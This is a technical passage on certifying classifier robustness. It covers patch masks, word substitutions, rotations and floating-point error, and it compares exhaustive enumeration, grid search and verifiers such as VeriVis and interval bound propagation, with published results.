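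- It applies each mask alone. At least one mask hides the patch completely, which leaves a masked version of the clean image, and the classifier is known to answer correctly on that. If all the answers agree, they therefore agree on the correct class.
- If they disagree, it takes each mask that gave a minority answer and adds every possible second mask. If the first mask hid the patch, all the answers are correct and the defence returns that class. If a first mask left the patch visible and gave a wrong answer, some second mask hides the patch and changes the answer, so the defence rejects that minority answer.
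- If it rejects every minority answer, it returns the majority answer. This must be correct, because a correct answer in the minority would have passed the previous step.

This enumeration is complete for pairs of masks but not for patches, because a wrong answer under one pair of masks shows only that the image may be vulnerable. Saxena and colleagues tested an ordinarily trained ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network, on larger versions of the signs. The procedure certified only 4.8% of 2,000 test images, yet the defended network classified 74.6% correctly when they added adversarial patches. They designed those patches to fool the undefended network, so an attack on the defence itself might have succeeded more often.

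Most of the failures came from masks over the middle of the sign, where the digits of a speed limit are. For a smaller network, each of the four central masks raised the error rate to between 50% and 59%, compared with about 3% for masks at the border, and none of the 651 speed-limit signs was certified. Saxena and colleagues then trained the networks on signs covered by random pairs of the same masks. The share of certified images rose from 4.8% to 60.0% for the ResNet-50 and from 1.7% to 53.5% for the smaller network. The ResNet-50's accuracy on clean signs fell from 96.1% to 93.7%.

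The certificate assumes that the patch lines up with the pixels. A sticker five pixels wide that straddles the grid touches six pixels in each direction, so with the same spacing between masks, each mask would have to be 10 by 10 pixels to guarantee that one of them hides the sticker wherever it is placed.

Covering all positions with masks is still common. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) describes almost all effective methods for certified patch detection as mask-based. The number of runs again depends on how many masks are applied at once. *MRCert* (2026) uses combinations of up to four, and 36 masks allow 82,251 combinations of four if masks may repeat. *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) applies one mask at a time but places the masks so that each patch position lies inside several of them. The number of runs then grows in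 proportion to the number of masks, whereas with pairs it grows with the square.

### Sentences with too many versions to list

Text provides the clearest case of a family that is finite but too large to list. A sentence of n words, each with s acceptable synonyms, has (s + 1)ⁿ versions, because each word can be kept or replaced by any of its synonyms. With four synonyms per word, ten words give about 9.8 million versions and twenty give about 95 trillion. Each additional word multiplies the total by five. By comparison, enlarging a 28 by 28 image to 29 by 29 adds only 841 patch placements to the original 7,714.

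Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, studied classifiers that label film reviews as favourable or unfavourable. They allowed up to eight substitutes for each word and ruled out those that made the text implausible. The median number of versions per review was 10³¹, and the maximum was 10²⁷¹. At 10,000 versions a second, checking every version of the median review would take about 3 × 10¹⁹ years.

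Limiting the number of changes a sentence may contain shortens the list. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, let each letter turn into one of its neighbours on the keyboard and set a maximum number of typos. The largest family in their collection of film-review sentences came from a sentence with 205 possible typos. That sentence has 206 versions with at most one typo, 21,116 with at most two and 1,436,026 with at most three. Allowing a fourth would bring the number to about 73 million, and Huang and colleagues found exhaustive checking impractical for limits of four or more.

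For up to three typos, Huang and colleagues could compare complete enumeration with HotFlip, an attack that searches for damaging substitutions without trying them all. A classifier they trained to resist HotFlip was right on 74.9% of the test sentences under that attack, but it was right on every version of the sentence for only 25.8%. For nearly half of the test sentences, then, the classifier withstood the attack although some combination of typos would have caused an error. In one example, HotFlip failed to change a classifier's prediction for "you've seen them a million times", but misspelling "seen" as "sern" changed the prediction from negative to positive.

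Jia and colleagues verify reviews in which every word may change at once, without listing the versions. A text classifier represents each word by a vector, a list of numbers. At each place in the review, Jia and colleagues find the lowest and highest value that each number takes over the original word and its substitutes. These ranges form a box that contains all the allowed vectors for that place, and interval bound propagation carries the boxes through the network. This method encloses the discrete family in a continuous one because the continuous one is easier to check. A review of 33 words with eight substitutes each has about 3 × 10³¹ versions, but its boxes are computed from only 297 vectors.

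A toy classifier shows why so few numbers can be enough. It adds up a fixed score for each word in a review and classifies the review as favourable if the total is positive.

| | Original | First substitute | Second substitute | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word 1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Word 2 | 0.2 | 0.0 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Word 3 | −0.3 | −0.2 | −0.35 | −0.35 |

The original review scores 0.8. Because the lowest values add up to 0.05, nine numbers are enough to prove that all 27 versions have a positive score.

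Real networks are harder to certify, because a box can contain vectors that belong to no word. Suppose a word has the vector (1, 0) and its only substitute has (0, 1). The smallest box around both also contains (0, 0). If the network adds the two numbers and subtracts 0.5, it gives both words a score of 0.5, but at (0, 0) the score is −0.5. The method is sound but not complete, because it cannot certify this network even though it is right on both words.

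The box is also larger than necessary when the number of changes is limited, because it contains even the sentence in which every letter has changed. Huang and colleagues therefore take the smallest convex shape (one without dents or holes) that contains the vectors of the original sentence and of every sentence with a single typo. To allow up to three typos, they stretch this shape to three times its size, keeping the original sentence's vector fixed. The enlarged shape contains every sentence with up to three typos and leaves out much of the box.

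Training can tighten these bounds. Jia and colleagues trained their classifiers to keep the bounds small and reached 75% accuracy on film reviews with adversarially chosen substitutions, compared with 8% after ordinary training and 35% after training on randomly altered reviews. Huang and colleagues trained a classifier similarly for typos. Complete enumeration confirmed that it classified every version with up to three typos correctly for 73.1% of the sentences, compared with 25.8% for the classifier trained to resist HotFlip. Its accuracy on unaltered sentences was 74.2%, compared with 79.8% after ordinary training. Computing the bounds takes about as much computation as two runs of the network, whereas enumeration can take more than 1.4 million runs. But the bounds were usually too loose to prove anything for networks without this training, and Huang and colleagues tested only networks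 with few layers.

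## Why testing a grid does not verify a continuous range

Enumeration works for shifts and patches because the list of cases comes to an end. A rotation has only one parameter, its angle, but no finite list contains every angle between 0° and 90°. Mohapatra and colleagues conclude that nobody can verify a continuously parameterised change by trying its values, "even if we only perturb one single parameter". Their argument has four steps:

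1. The parameter can take every real value in an interval.
2. One run of the classifier settles one value of the parameter.
3. Any finite number of runs therefore leaves some values untested.
4. So testing values one by one cannot establish that m(ε) > 0 for every ε in E.

In their example, an attacker tries a million evenly spaced angles from 0° to 90°. Neighbouring angles are about 0.00009° apart, such as 30° and 30.00009°. Even if the classifier is right at both, it may be wrong at some angle between them. A million runs at 10,000 images a second take 100 seconds, so computing time is not the obstacle.

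### A failure between two tested angles

A small formula shows how this can happen. Suppose that the margin for one image depends on the angle θ as follows:

t = (θ − 30.000045) / 0.00002

m(θ) = 1 − 2·[ReLU(t + 1) − 2·ReLU(t) + ReLU(t − 1)]

The expression in square brackets is 0 up to t = −1, rises in a straight line to 1 at t = 0, falls in a straight line back to 0 at t = 1, and stays there.

| Angle θ | t | Value in brackets | Margin |
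|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | −2.25 | 0 | 1 |
| 30.000035° | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 30.000045° | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 30.000055° | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 30.00009° | 2.25 | 0 | 1 |

The classifier fails between 30.000035° and 30.000055°, a range 0.00002° wide, yet its margin is 1 at all one million grid angles. Three ReLU units are enough to produce such a narrow failure.

Suppose a second classifier has a margin of 1 at every angle. The million tests give identical results for both classifiers, although only the second is robust. A program that uses only these results must give both the same verdict. If the verdict is "robust", the program is unsound, and if it is "don't know", the program has failed to verify the second classifier. Measuring the slope of the margin at each tested angle would not help, because both margins are flat there.

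The formula takes the angle as its input, whereas an image classifier receives pixels. A network can still detect tiny changes of angle through the pixel values. When an image rotates, the position from which software reads a pixel 10 pixels from the centre moves by about 0.17 pixels per degree. If that pixel lies on an edge where brightness rises from 0 to 1 within one pixel, its value changes by roughly 0.000016 between 30° and 30.00009°. Rounding to 256 brightness levels would usually hide this difference, but verifiers generally treat pixel values as real numbers.

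To produce the spike from so small a difference, the margin would have to change by about 570,000 for each unit of that pixel's brightness. Ordinary training may be unlikely to produce anything so steep, but this is an assumption about the network's weights that the million tests did not confirm. Training can also produce hidden failures, as *SoundnessBench* shows, although it planted them in its networks on purpose.

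### Finer grids, adaptive tests and random angles

A finer grid would catch this particual spike. The failing range is 0.00002° wide, so a grid with that spacing or less has at least one angle inside it. Such a grid needs 4.5 million steps to cover 0° to 90°. But a narrower spike can fit between the angles of any grid. For a grid with spacing h, it is enough to centre the spike halfway between two grid angles and replace 0.00002 in the formula by h/4.5. The network still needs only three ReLU units. A fine enough grid would catch any one of these failures, but no single grid catches them all, and a tester has to choose the grid without knowing how narrow the failure is.

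A tester could instead use a program that chooses each angle based on the earlier results. Suppose the program runs on the classifier whose margin is always 1. If it ever stops and reports "robust", it has tested only finitely many angles, so we can alter the classifier by putting a spike in a gap between them. On the altered classifier, the program gets the same results, so it tests the same angles and reports "robust" again, this time wrongly.

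The program could also keep halving the grid spacing indefinitely. It would eventually find any failure that fills an interval, however short, but on a robust network it would never stop. Repeated refinement can therefore refute robustness when the failures fill an interval, but it can never confirm that a network is robust.

If the angles are chosen at random instead of from a grid, whether the test finds a failure depends on chance. If a fraction p of the range fails, the chance that N independent samples all miss it is (1 − p)^N. The spike takes up one part in 4.5 million of the range from 0° to 90°, so a million random angles miss it about 80% of the time. A 95% chance of finding it requires about 13.5 million angles.

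If a million random angles all succeed, the failing angles add up to less than about 0.00027°, with 95% confidence. That may be good enough where angles arise by chance and an occasional error does little harm. But it does not prove that every angle is safe, and an attacker who can choose the angle needs only one that fails. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues, 2026) calls it invalid to infer robustness from an attack's failure.

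### What the argument leaves open

Mohapatra and colleagues conclude that testing cannot establish robustness because some values remain untested. This assumes, though they do not say so, that nothing else is known about what happens between the tested values. With enough further knowledge, testing can establish robustness. With nearest-neighbour interpolation, for instance, a whole range of angles can produce the same image, so one run gives the result for all of them. Pei and colleagues also call it infeasible to try every angle from −10° to 10°, but they use this property to reduce a continuous range to a finite list of values to test.

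Knowledge of the classifier can also rule out failures between tested points. If someone proved that the margin never changes by more than 20,000 per degree, then margins of 1 at 30° and 30.00009° would guarantee that no failure lies between them. The spike needs a slope of 100,000 per degree, so this bound would exclude it.

The argument therefore proves only that running a classifier at finitely many parameter values, with no other information about the classifier or the transformation, cannot establish that the classifier is robust over an interval. It doesn't rule out verification, and Mohapatra and colleagues give it as the reason for building a verifier.

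Verifiers can succeed on continuous ranges. Cohen and colleagues tested theirs on 100 MNIST digits, allowing every rotation from −30° to 30°. The network classified 98 correctly before any rotation, and the verifier certified all 98, taking 0.40 seconds per image. The method samples angles and fits straight lines below and above each pixel's values at those angles. It then moves the lines outwards to cover every value the pixel could take between samples. The samples help make the proof precise, but the proof is sound because of a proved limit on how fast the pixel values can change.

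### Limits from above and below

Grid search is still useful as an attack, because the smallest failing parameter it finds is an upper bound on the true robust range. A certificate gives a lower bound. If every grid point up to some value passes, that value is not a bound in either direction. On the classifier with the spike, the million-angle grid finds no failure up to 90°, but the true robust range, measured from 0°, ends at 30.000035°.

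For continuous changes, Mohapatra and colleagues averaged each of the two limits over 200 test images. Each row below shows one network, and hue is in degrees around the colour wheel.

| Change | Dataset | Average certificate | Average limit from grid search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | MNIST | 46.2° | 51.4° |
| Rotation | GTSRB | 31.5° | 33.4° |
| Rotation | CIFAR-10 | 14.8° | 37.5° |
| Hue | GTSRB | 138.6° | 143.3° |
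| Hue | CIFAR-10 | 58.4° | 87.4° |

The two limits on the average robust range are within two degrees of each other for rotated traffic signs, but nearly 23 degrees apart for rotated CIFAR-10 photographs. The two averages cannot show how much of this larger gap comes from failures the grid missed and how much from imprecision in the verifier. Mohapatra and colleagues report that their method's bounds are loose for rotation because pixel values depend on the angle in a strongly non-linear way. Adding more angles to the grid could lower the figures on the right but would not change the certificates.

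### Grid, random and gradient search compared

Engstrom and colleagues compared grid search with two other attacks in a paper first circulated in 2017 as *A Rotation and a Translation Suffice*. Their grid had 775 combinations of rotation and shift, with angles spaced 2° apart. For random search, they drew ten combinations for each image and kept the one on which the classifier did worst.

The gradient search started at a random combination and took 200 small steps, each in the direction that increased the loss fastest. The loss is a number that grows as the classifier's output gets worse. The table gives the accuracy of ordinarily trained classifiers under each attack.

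| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 99.3% | 92.6% | 76.0% |
| Gradient search | 79.8% | 62.7% | 63.1% |
| Worst of ten random combinations | 73.3% | 20.1% | 47.8% |
| Grid search | 26.0% | 2.8% | 31.4% |

Ten random guesses did more damage than 200 gradient-guided steps on every dataset. This surprised researchers because gradient methods consistently come close to the worst case when an attack changes each pixel separately. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against angle and shift and found many low peaks. A search that only climbs stops at one of these, even if a much higher peak is nearby. On MNIST there were fewer peaks but large flat regions, where the slope gives the search no direction. The spike is an extreme case of this, since its margin is flat except within 0.00002° of the centre.

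Relying on gradient search alone could have been badly misleading. One ImageNet classifier, trained on randomly rotated and shifted images, classified 65.96% of unchanged images correctly and 66.05% when gradient search chose the rotations and shifts, which would suggest that they did no harm. Its accuracy fell to 32.90% when grid search chose them.

The later paper *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-scale Neural Networks* (2023) searches more systematically, repeatedly dividing the parameter space to look for the worst transformation anywhere in it. The guarantee of finding that transformation depends on a limit to how fast the network's output can change, and again, test results alone do not supply this limit.

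Even when Engstrom and colleagues varied only one parameter, the rotation angle, trying 31 angles per image reduced the CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy from 92.6% to 24.7%. The angles that fooled a classifier often did not form one continuous range. It could misclassify an image at one angle, classify it correctly at a larger one and misclassify it again at a still larger one. Correct answers at two neighbouring grid angles are therefore weak evidence about the angles between them.

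The grid search that Engstrom and colleagues call exhaustive, and whose result they treat as the "ground truth", covered only the 775 combinations. On ImageNet, they allowed shifts of up to 24 pixels in each direction, and the grid tried 25 of the 2,401 possible whole-pixel shifts. The 31.4% is therefore an upper limit on accuracy under the worst rotation and shift. A finer grid quickly takes much more computation, since halving the spacing for all three parameters raises the number of combinations from 775 to 4,941.

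### How much a coarse grid misses

*Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml, 2019) measured the effect of a finer grid. It compared the 775-point grid with a 7,500-point grid of 75 angles, ten horizontal shifts and ten vertical shifts, over the same rotations of up to 30° and shifts of up to 3 pixels. The networks below were trained on the worst of ten random transformations of each image. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

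| Dataset | Accuracy on the 775-point grid | Accuracy on the 7,500-point grid |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 89.75% | 89.29% |
| CIFAR-10 | 70.35% | 68.28% |
| CIFAR-100 | 38.21% | 36.04% |

On CIFAR-100, the finer grid found failures in at least 5.7% of the images that had passed all 775 tests. If both grids run in even steps from one end of each range to the other, they share only 12 combinations, so the finer grid can miss failures that the coarser one finds. These missed failures cancel out part of the difference between the two grids' results, so the real share may be higher.

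Yang and colleagues regard the drop in accuracy as slight and use the smaller grid for their other experiments. That is reasonable for comparing training methods, since an error of one or two percentage points rarely changes which method performs best. It is not good enough for verifying individual images. Treating 775 successes as proof would have meant wrongly declaring those CIFAR-100 images robust, and the 7,500-point grid also leaves values between its points untested.

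Their gradient results also agree with those of Engstrom and colleagues. A CIFAR-10 network trained against gradient search scored 89.9% under that attack and 69.7% under grid search.

More recently, Swaminathan and Akgün (2026) studied a different kind of two-parameter family in *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*. They took four images to which a classifier gave the same label, joined them in a loop, and tried to fill the loop with a continuous surface of images that all kept this label. Where a test point on a patch of the surface had the wrong label, they divided the patch into four and adjusted any new corner that was also wrong. They accepted a patch once every point on its test grid had the right label, or once its four corners had the right label and were nearly identical images.

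Swaminathan and Akgün first tried to make each surface by directly blending the four images. Depending on the classifier, between 58.5% and 93.5% of these blends failed the grid test, meaning that some image inside had the wrong label even though all four corners were right. These figures are for blends of different photographs and do not apply to rotations. All 6,000 surfaces they finally built for six ImageNet classifiers passed, but they describe this as a check at sampled points, which does not establish the labels of the images between those points.

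## Whether digital images make a continuous range finite

When software rounds a transformed image to whole-number positions and brightness levels, slightly different angles produce the same image. Only finitely many images can then arise, so a verifier can enumerate them and run the classifier on each one. Pei and colleagues built a verification system called VeriVis on this exception to the argument against testing, which relies on each run of the classifier checking only one parameter value.

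A 28 by 28 grey-scale image can show 256⁷⁸⁴ different pictures, so finiteness alone does not help much. The objection is still serious because rotating an image or changing its brightness produces very few of these pictures, and a program can work out beforehand which parameter values produce them.

### Critical parameter values

Pei and colleagues call the values in an increasing list c₁, c₂, …, c_k critical parameter values if, for every c between two neighbours on the list, the image g(x, c) is identical to the image at one of those neighbours. If the list also includes both ends of the allowed range, running the classifier on the k corresponding images is enough to check every value in the range.

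Brightness is the simplest case. Suppose software adds an amount b to each pixel's level, rounds the result and limits it to the range 0 to 255. Adding 3.2 has the same effect as adding 3, because the original levels are whole numbers. Every real b therefore has the same effect as one of the 511 whole numbers from −255 to 255.

Contrast multiplies each level by a factor instead. A pixel at level 100 rounds to 150 for factors from 1.495 up to 1.505, where it changes to 151. A pixel at level 60 changes at other factors. There are 256 possible old levels and 256 new ones, so at most 65,536 factors are critical, however large the image is.

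For other transformations, Pei and colleagues separate where a pixel goes from what happens to its level. Their algorithm builds the list in five steps:

1. Take one pixel of the image.
2. Find every grid position to which the transformation can move it within the allowed range.
3. For each such position, solve for a parameter value that moves the pixel there, and add this value to the list if it lies in the range.
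4. If the transformation also changes levels, do the same for every level the pixel can take.
5. Repeat for all the pixels, then sort the list.

These steps do not depend on the classifier. For rotation, they do not depend on the image's pixel values either, so the same list of angles works for every classifier and every image of the same size.

### Rotating a 3 by 3 image

When a 3×3 image is rotated anticlockwise by an angle θ about its centre, (0, 0), under nearest-neighbour interpolation, the middle pixel on the right side, at (1, 0), traces back to (cos θ, −sin θ). The vertical coordinate reaches −0.5 at 30° and the horizontal coordinate falls to 0.5 at 60°, so the pixel's source changes at those two angles. The sources of the other three pixels in the middle of a side change at the same angles.

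The top right corner, at (1, 1), traces back to (cos θ + sin θ, cos θ − sin θ). The first coordinate stays between 1 and 1.42, so it always rounds to 1. The second passes 0.5 at about 24.3° and −0.5 at about 65.7°, and the other corners change at the same angles. The range from 0° to 90° therefore contains four critical angles, which separate five images.

| Angle | Top row | Middle row | Bottom row |
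|---|---|---|---|
| 0° to 24.3° | 1 2 3 | 4 5 6 | 7 8 9 |
| 24.3° to 30° | 2 2 6 | 4 5 6 | 4 8 8 |
| 30° to 60° | 2 3 6 | 1 5 9 | 4 7 8 |
| 60° to 65.7° | 2 6 6 | 2 5 8 | 4 4 8 |
| 65.7° to 90° | 3 6 9 | 2 5 8 | 1 4 7 |

Pei and colleagues find the critical angles with a formula. If a pixel starts at (i, j) and crosses the halfway line between two grid positions at (i′, j′), the angle is

c = arccos[ (i·i′ + j·j′) / (√(i² + j²) · √(i′² + j′²)) ]

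For a start at (1, 0) and a crossing at (√3/2, 1/2), this gives 30°. Their paper prints the numerator as i·j + i′·j′, presumably a misprint, since that would give 64.3°.

As printed, the third step of the algorithm allows any angle that moves the pixel to the right place. The angles might be 10°, 45° and 80° for the corners, and 15°, 45° and 75° for the sides. Tests at these angles would miss the second and fourth images in the table.

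Testing only the crossing angles can fail too. At exactly 30°, the four side pixels trace back to points halfway between two grid positions. If halves round up, only two of them change source. The resulting image has the rows 2 3 6, 1 5 6 and 4 8 8 and appears at no other angle. All four crossing angles produce such mixtures, so a check of 0°, 90° and the four crossings would miss the three middle images, including the one produced by every angle between 30° and 60°.

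In *Incremental and Transitive Discrete Rotations*, Nouvel and Rémila call the crossing angles hinge angles. They point out that a full turn has twice as many different rotations as hinge angles, one for each hinge angle and one for each gap between neighbours. A full check therefore tests every hinge angle and an angle inside every gap, which makes nine runs between 0° and 90° for the small image. They also describe each hinge angle by three whole numbers and sort the angles without computing a sine or cosine, so rounding errors cannot put two close angles in the wrong order.

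### How fast the lists grow

The table gives the growth rates that Pei and colleagues derive for an image of n pixels, and the longest lists for the ranges they tested.

| Change | Range tested | Growth | Values at 224 × 224 | Values at 299 × 299 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | −100 to 100 levels | constant | 200 | 200 |
| Contrast | factor 0.5 to 2 | constant | 32,512 | 32,512 |
| Translation | 10 pixels each way | n | 400 | 400 |
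| Occlusion | one patch, any position | n | 33,856 | 67,081 |
| Rotation | −2° to 2° | n² | 95,496 | 225,552 |
| Scale | factors 0.99 to 1.01 | n² | 244,036 | 788,544 |
| Shear | −0.01 to 0.01 | n³ | 250,000 | 810,000 |

The counts for brightness and translation leave out one end of each range; with both ends included, they would be 201 and 441. Scale and shear each have two parameters, one horizontal and one vertical. In scaling, each of the w columns can land on any of w columns, so there are at most w² horizontal factors. Likewise, h rows allow at most h² vertical factors, which gives at most w²h² = n² pairs.

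These rates are upper limits, and rotation stays well below its limit. Nouvel and Rémila prove that an image of radius m has fewer than 8m³ hinge angles. Since the radius grows with the square root of the number of pixels n, the number of hinge angles grows no faster than n^1.5.

A rough calculation shows where the cube comes from. When a square image of side s turns through a small angle of Δ radians, each pixel moves vertically by its horizontal distance from the centre times Δ, and horizontally by its vertical distance from the centre times Δ. The two distances from the centre add up to s/2 on average, so the s² pixels together cross about s³Δ/2 halfway lines. Four pixels a quarter turn apart always cross at the same angles, which leaves about s³Δ/8 distinct angles. For −2° to 2°, this comes to about 98,000 at side 224 and 233,000 at side 299, within 4% of the reported counts. The introduction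 to VeriVis gives 95,496 as the count for a 299 by 299 image, but its results table lists that count for 224 by 224, which agrees with this estimate.

At 224 by 224 pixels, the critical angles are about 0.00004° apart on average, less than half the spacing of the million-angle grid that Mohapatra and colleagues used as their example. There are roughly two million critical angles between 0° and 90°, so a million evenly spaced angles would skip many of the images that a rounded rotation produces, even though the number of those images is finite.

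### What VeriVis found

Pei and colleagues tested six ImageNet classifiers, five commercial image recognition services, and four networks that steer a car. They applied the seven changes in the table, plus reflection, two kinds of smoothing, and two filters that replace each pixel with the darkest or lightest one nearby. A classifier failed if its top prediction changed, and a steering network failed if its output moved by more than 0.1.

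Checking all rotations up to 2° in either direction took 714.5 seconds per image for VGG-19, a 19-layer ImageNet classifier, and checking shear took 1,863.5 seconds. Over ten test images, VGG-19's prediction changed at an average of 25,308 of the 95,496 angles.

The exhaustive check also found up to 64.8 times as many failing brightness values as a gradient search did. The failing values often followed no pattern, much like the failing angles Engstrom and colleagues found.

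Pei and colleagues tested the MobileNet classifier on 100,000 images against four changes, each with only three or four critical values. Depending on the change, between 28.5% and 34.6% of the images passed at every critical value, compared with the classifier's ordinary accuracy of 70.7%.

A method that needs only a model's answers can still be too slow and expensive to run in full on commercial services. Each query cost $0.001, and Google's service took about 0.9 seconds to reply. One rotation check at 224 by 224 pixels would have cost about $95 and taken 24 hours, so Pei and colleagues ran only the shorter lists on these services.

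### Where in the pipeline the rounding happens

The argument so far depends on a rounding step between the transformation and the classifier. Some software has one, such as a program that rotates a stored photograph, saves it with 256 levels per pixel and passes the file to a classifier. For such a program, the objection refutes the original claim that nobody can enumerate a continuous family.

Pei and colleagues handle combined changes by pairing every value on one list with every value on the other. This is correct if the software rounds after each change, but if it rounds only once, at the end, the paired lists can miss some of the images it produces. For example, a pixel at level 1 that is multiplied by 1.2 and then increased by 0.4 reaches 1.6, which rounds to 2. If the software also rounds after the multiplication, 1.2 becomes 1, adding 0.4 gives 1.4, and the pixel ends at 1.

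Interpolation changes the count much more. Take the row of levels 0, 0, 255, 255 and shift it to the right by a fraction s of a pixel. Under nearest-neighbour interpolation, the third pixel is either 255 or 0, so the shift produces two different rows. Under bilinear interpolation, the third pixel is 255·(1 − s), which rounds to every level from 255 to 0 as s increases, so the shift produces 256 rows. The family is still finite, with a critical value of s wherever the unrounded third pixel passes a half level, such as 254.5.

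The same happens to each pixel of a rotated image. Inside one patch of four neighbouring pixels, the interpolated value equals a given half level at no more than four angles per turn, unless the value is constant. A program could therefore compute all these angles. VeriVis counts rotations only for nearest-neighbour rounding, and there appears to be no published count for bilinear interpolation followed by rounding.

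Rotating a 224 by 224 image from −2° to 2° moves the traced positions by roughly 392,000 pixels in total, adding horizontal and vertical movement. If the picture's brightness changes by ten levels per pixel on average, there are about 3.9 million critical angles for a grey-scale image and about 12 million for a colour one. VGG-19 processed images in batches at 5.9 milliseconds each, so the check would take around 6 hours for the grey-scale image and 19 hours for the colour one. The critical angles also depend on the picture, so a program would have to compute a new list for every photograph. A smooth sky has far fewer than a gravel path. Fischer, Baader and Vechev's judgement that listing becomes infeasible under bilinear interpolation is fair in practice, although listing remains mathematically possible.

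Much machine-learning code passes the transformed image to the network as decimals, without rounding. Mohapatra and colleagues assume this, because they treat the transformation and the classifier as a single function of ε. The third pixel in the shifted row is then 1 − s, so every s gives a different input. If the parameters and pixels are real numbers, there are infinitely many inputs and no list of critical values, so the original argument still holds.

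A result for rounded images does not carry over to unrounded ones, or vice versa. Suppose a classifier fails only when the third pixel lies between levels 100.2 and 100.8. It passes all 256 rounded rows but fails on the unrounded row at s = 0.606, where the pixel is at about 100.5. A proof for unrounded images can also miss images that rounding produces. Changing the contrast of two pixels at levels 10 and 21 keeps the second at 2.1 times the first, but at a factor of 1.06, rounding gives 11 and 22, a pair that the unrounded change never produces. To cover rounded images as well, a verifier could let every pixel differ by up to half a level from its calculated value, though this enlarges the set to verify.

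Changes to a physical scene in front of a camera are even harder to enumerate. The camera also stores pixel values as whole numbers, so it can record only finitely many pictures, but those values depend on the lens, the light, the exposure and random sensor noise. Without a formula relating the scene's angle to the stored picture, a program cannot calculate the angles at which the picture changes. Photographing the scene at many angles would not replace the formula, because two photographs taken at the same angle can differ.

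Pei and colleagues acknowledge part of this difficulty, writing that fog and rain are hard to reproduce with simple transformations and that many large search spaces, such as those for changing light with shadows, may allow only probabilistic checks. To imitate fog, they laid a foggy mask over each image, smoothed the mask by different amounts and checked every size of smoothing, finding hundreds of failures. A system that passed would have handled every version of the artificial fog, but this would be little evidence of how it would handle a real foggy road.

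### Counting floating-point numbers

A second form of the objection applies even when pixels are not rounded to whole levels, because there are only finitely many floating-point numbers. In the common 32-bit format, one bit holds the sign, eight hold the exponent and 23 hold the digits (Tsao and Talbot, 2026, *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*). A program that reads its angle in this format can receive only 1,119,092,737 different angles from 0° to 90°.

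A sweep through all of them would find the narrow spike from the earlier argument. Near 30°, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are about 0.0000019° apart, so 47 of them lie between 30° and 30.00009°, and about ten of those fall inside the range where that classifier fails. At 5.9 milliseconds per image, the sweep would take about 76 days for a single photograph. Most of that time would go on rotations smaller than 1°, which account for 95% of the numbers. The remaining 54 million or so, from 1° to 90°, would take less than four days.

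So the claim that the values cannot be enumerated is strictly false for one 32-bit parameter, but it quickly becomes true in practice with more parameters or higher precision. Two such parameters, each ranging from 0 to 90, give about 1.25 × 10¹⁸ pairs, and testing them at the same speed would take over 200 million years. The single angle stored in 64 bits has about 4.6 × 10¹⁸ possible values, which would take nearly 900 million years to test.

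### Proofs over real numbers and networks that round

Verifiers avoid these counts by treating parameters, pixels and weights as real numbers. This creates the gap between the proof and the program that Cordeiro and colleagues describe, because rounding and the order of operations affect what the running network computes. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the example 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which equals 1 in real arithmetic but 0 in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, because the format cannot represent 2²⁴ + 1.

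*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) was an early demonstration that floating-point error matters in verification. Jia and Rinard efficiently found inputs that two verifiers had wrongly declared safe. Szász and colleagues went further and built networks that detect the precision or order of the arithmetic and change their behaviour accordingly. Such a network can be harmless in exact arithmetic but give wrong answers on a particular kind of machine. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable. Verifying with exact arithmetic would not help, because the proof would still describe the network as computed exactly rather than as the machine runs it.

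Enumeration runs the deployed program itself, but on parallel hardware the order of additions may vary between runs. One run per image is then not enough to determine the program's answer, at least when the image's margin is close to zero.

The verifier's own arithmetic also rounds. A standard precaution is to compute a lower and an upper limit for each quantity, rounding the lower one down and the upper one up, so that the true value stays between them. Tsao and Talbot built a solver called JET this way and compared it with four established verifiers on nine small test problems, with the verifiers' built-in attacks switched off. α,β-CROWN and the GPU version of PyRAT each declared two networks safe although counterexamples existed. JET gave no wrong answers, but it solved only two of the nine problems within five minutes. Tsao and Talbot attribute the wrong verdicts to floating-point errors,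 though nine problems are too few to show how often such errors occur.

Szász and colleagues prove that bounds on the exact value need not contain the value a deployed network computes, because the network may add the same numbers in a different order. One response is to verify the program instead of the mathematical formula. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers write the network as a program, usually in C, and check it with general software verification tools. These tools handle rounding exactly as the program performs it, but so far only for small networks. The largest network in the paper's benchmark has about 170,000 parameters, and the tools solve few of the benchmark's problems.

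Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, measured how much the difference between exact and floating-point arithmetic matters for ordinary image classifiers. The certifier he studied relies on a proved limit to how fast a network's scores can change. It is formally verified and computes in exact arithmetic, but it assumes that the network does too. Its certificates cover small changes to all pixels, not semantic changes.

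For each of three normally trained networks, Murray found certified images that the running network classified differently after a permitted change with an ℓ2 size of at most about 0.000002. He then searched for failures at the sizes people use in practice, such as 0.3 for MNIST, allowing only images with whole-number pixel levels, and found none. Rounding errors in normally trained networks are usually much smaller than the safety margin the certifier leaves.

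That safety margin is no guarantee, because the certifier never checks how large the rounding errors are. Murray added a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and subtracted the effect in the output layer. The two steps almost cancel in exact arithmetic. The altered network still classified 98.33% of test images correctly, down from 98.40%, but the large numbers caused large rounding errors in 32-bit arithmetic. The certifier approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test images, and a search found failures within the certified range for 24 of those it approved. Similar alterations led to 204 false certificates for pictures of clothing and 370 for CIFAR-10. All the images involved had whole-number pixel levels, so rounding the pixels does not remove this problem.

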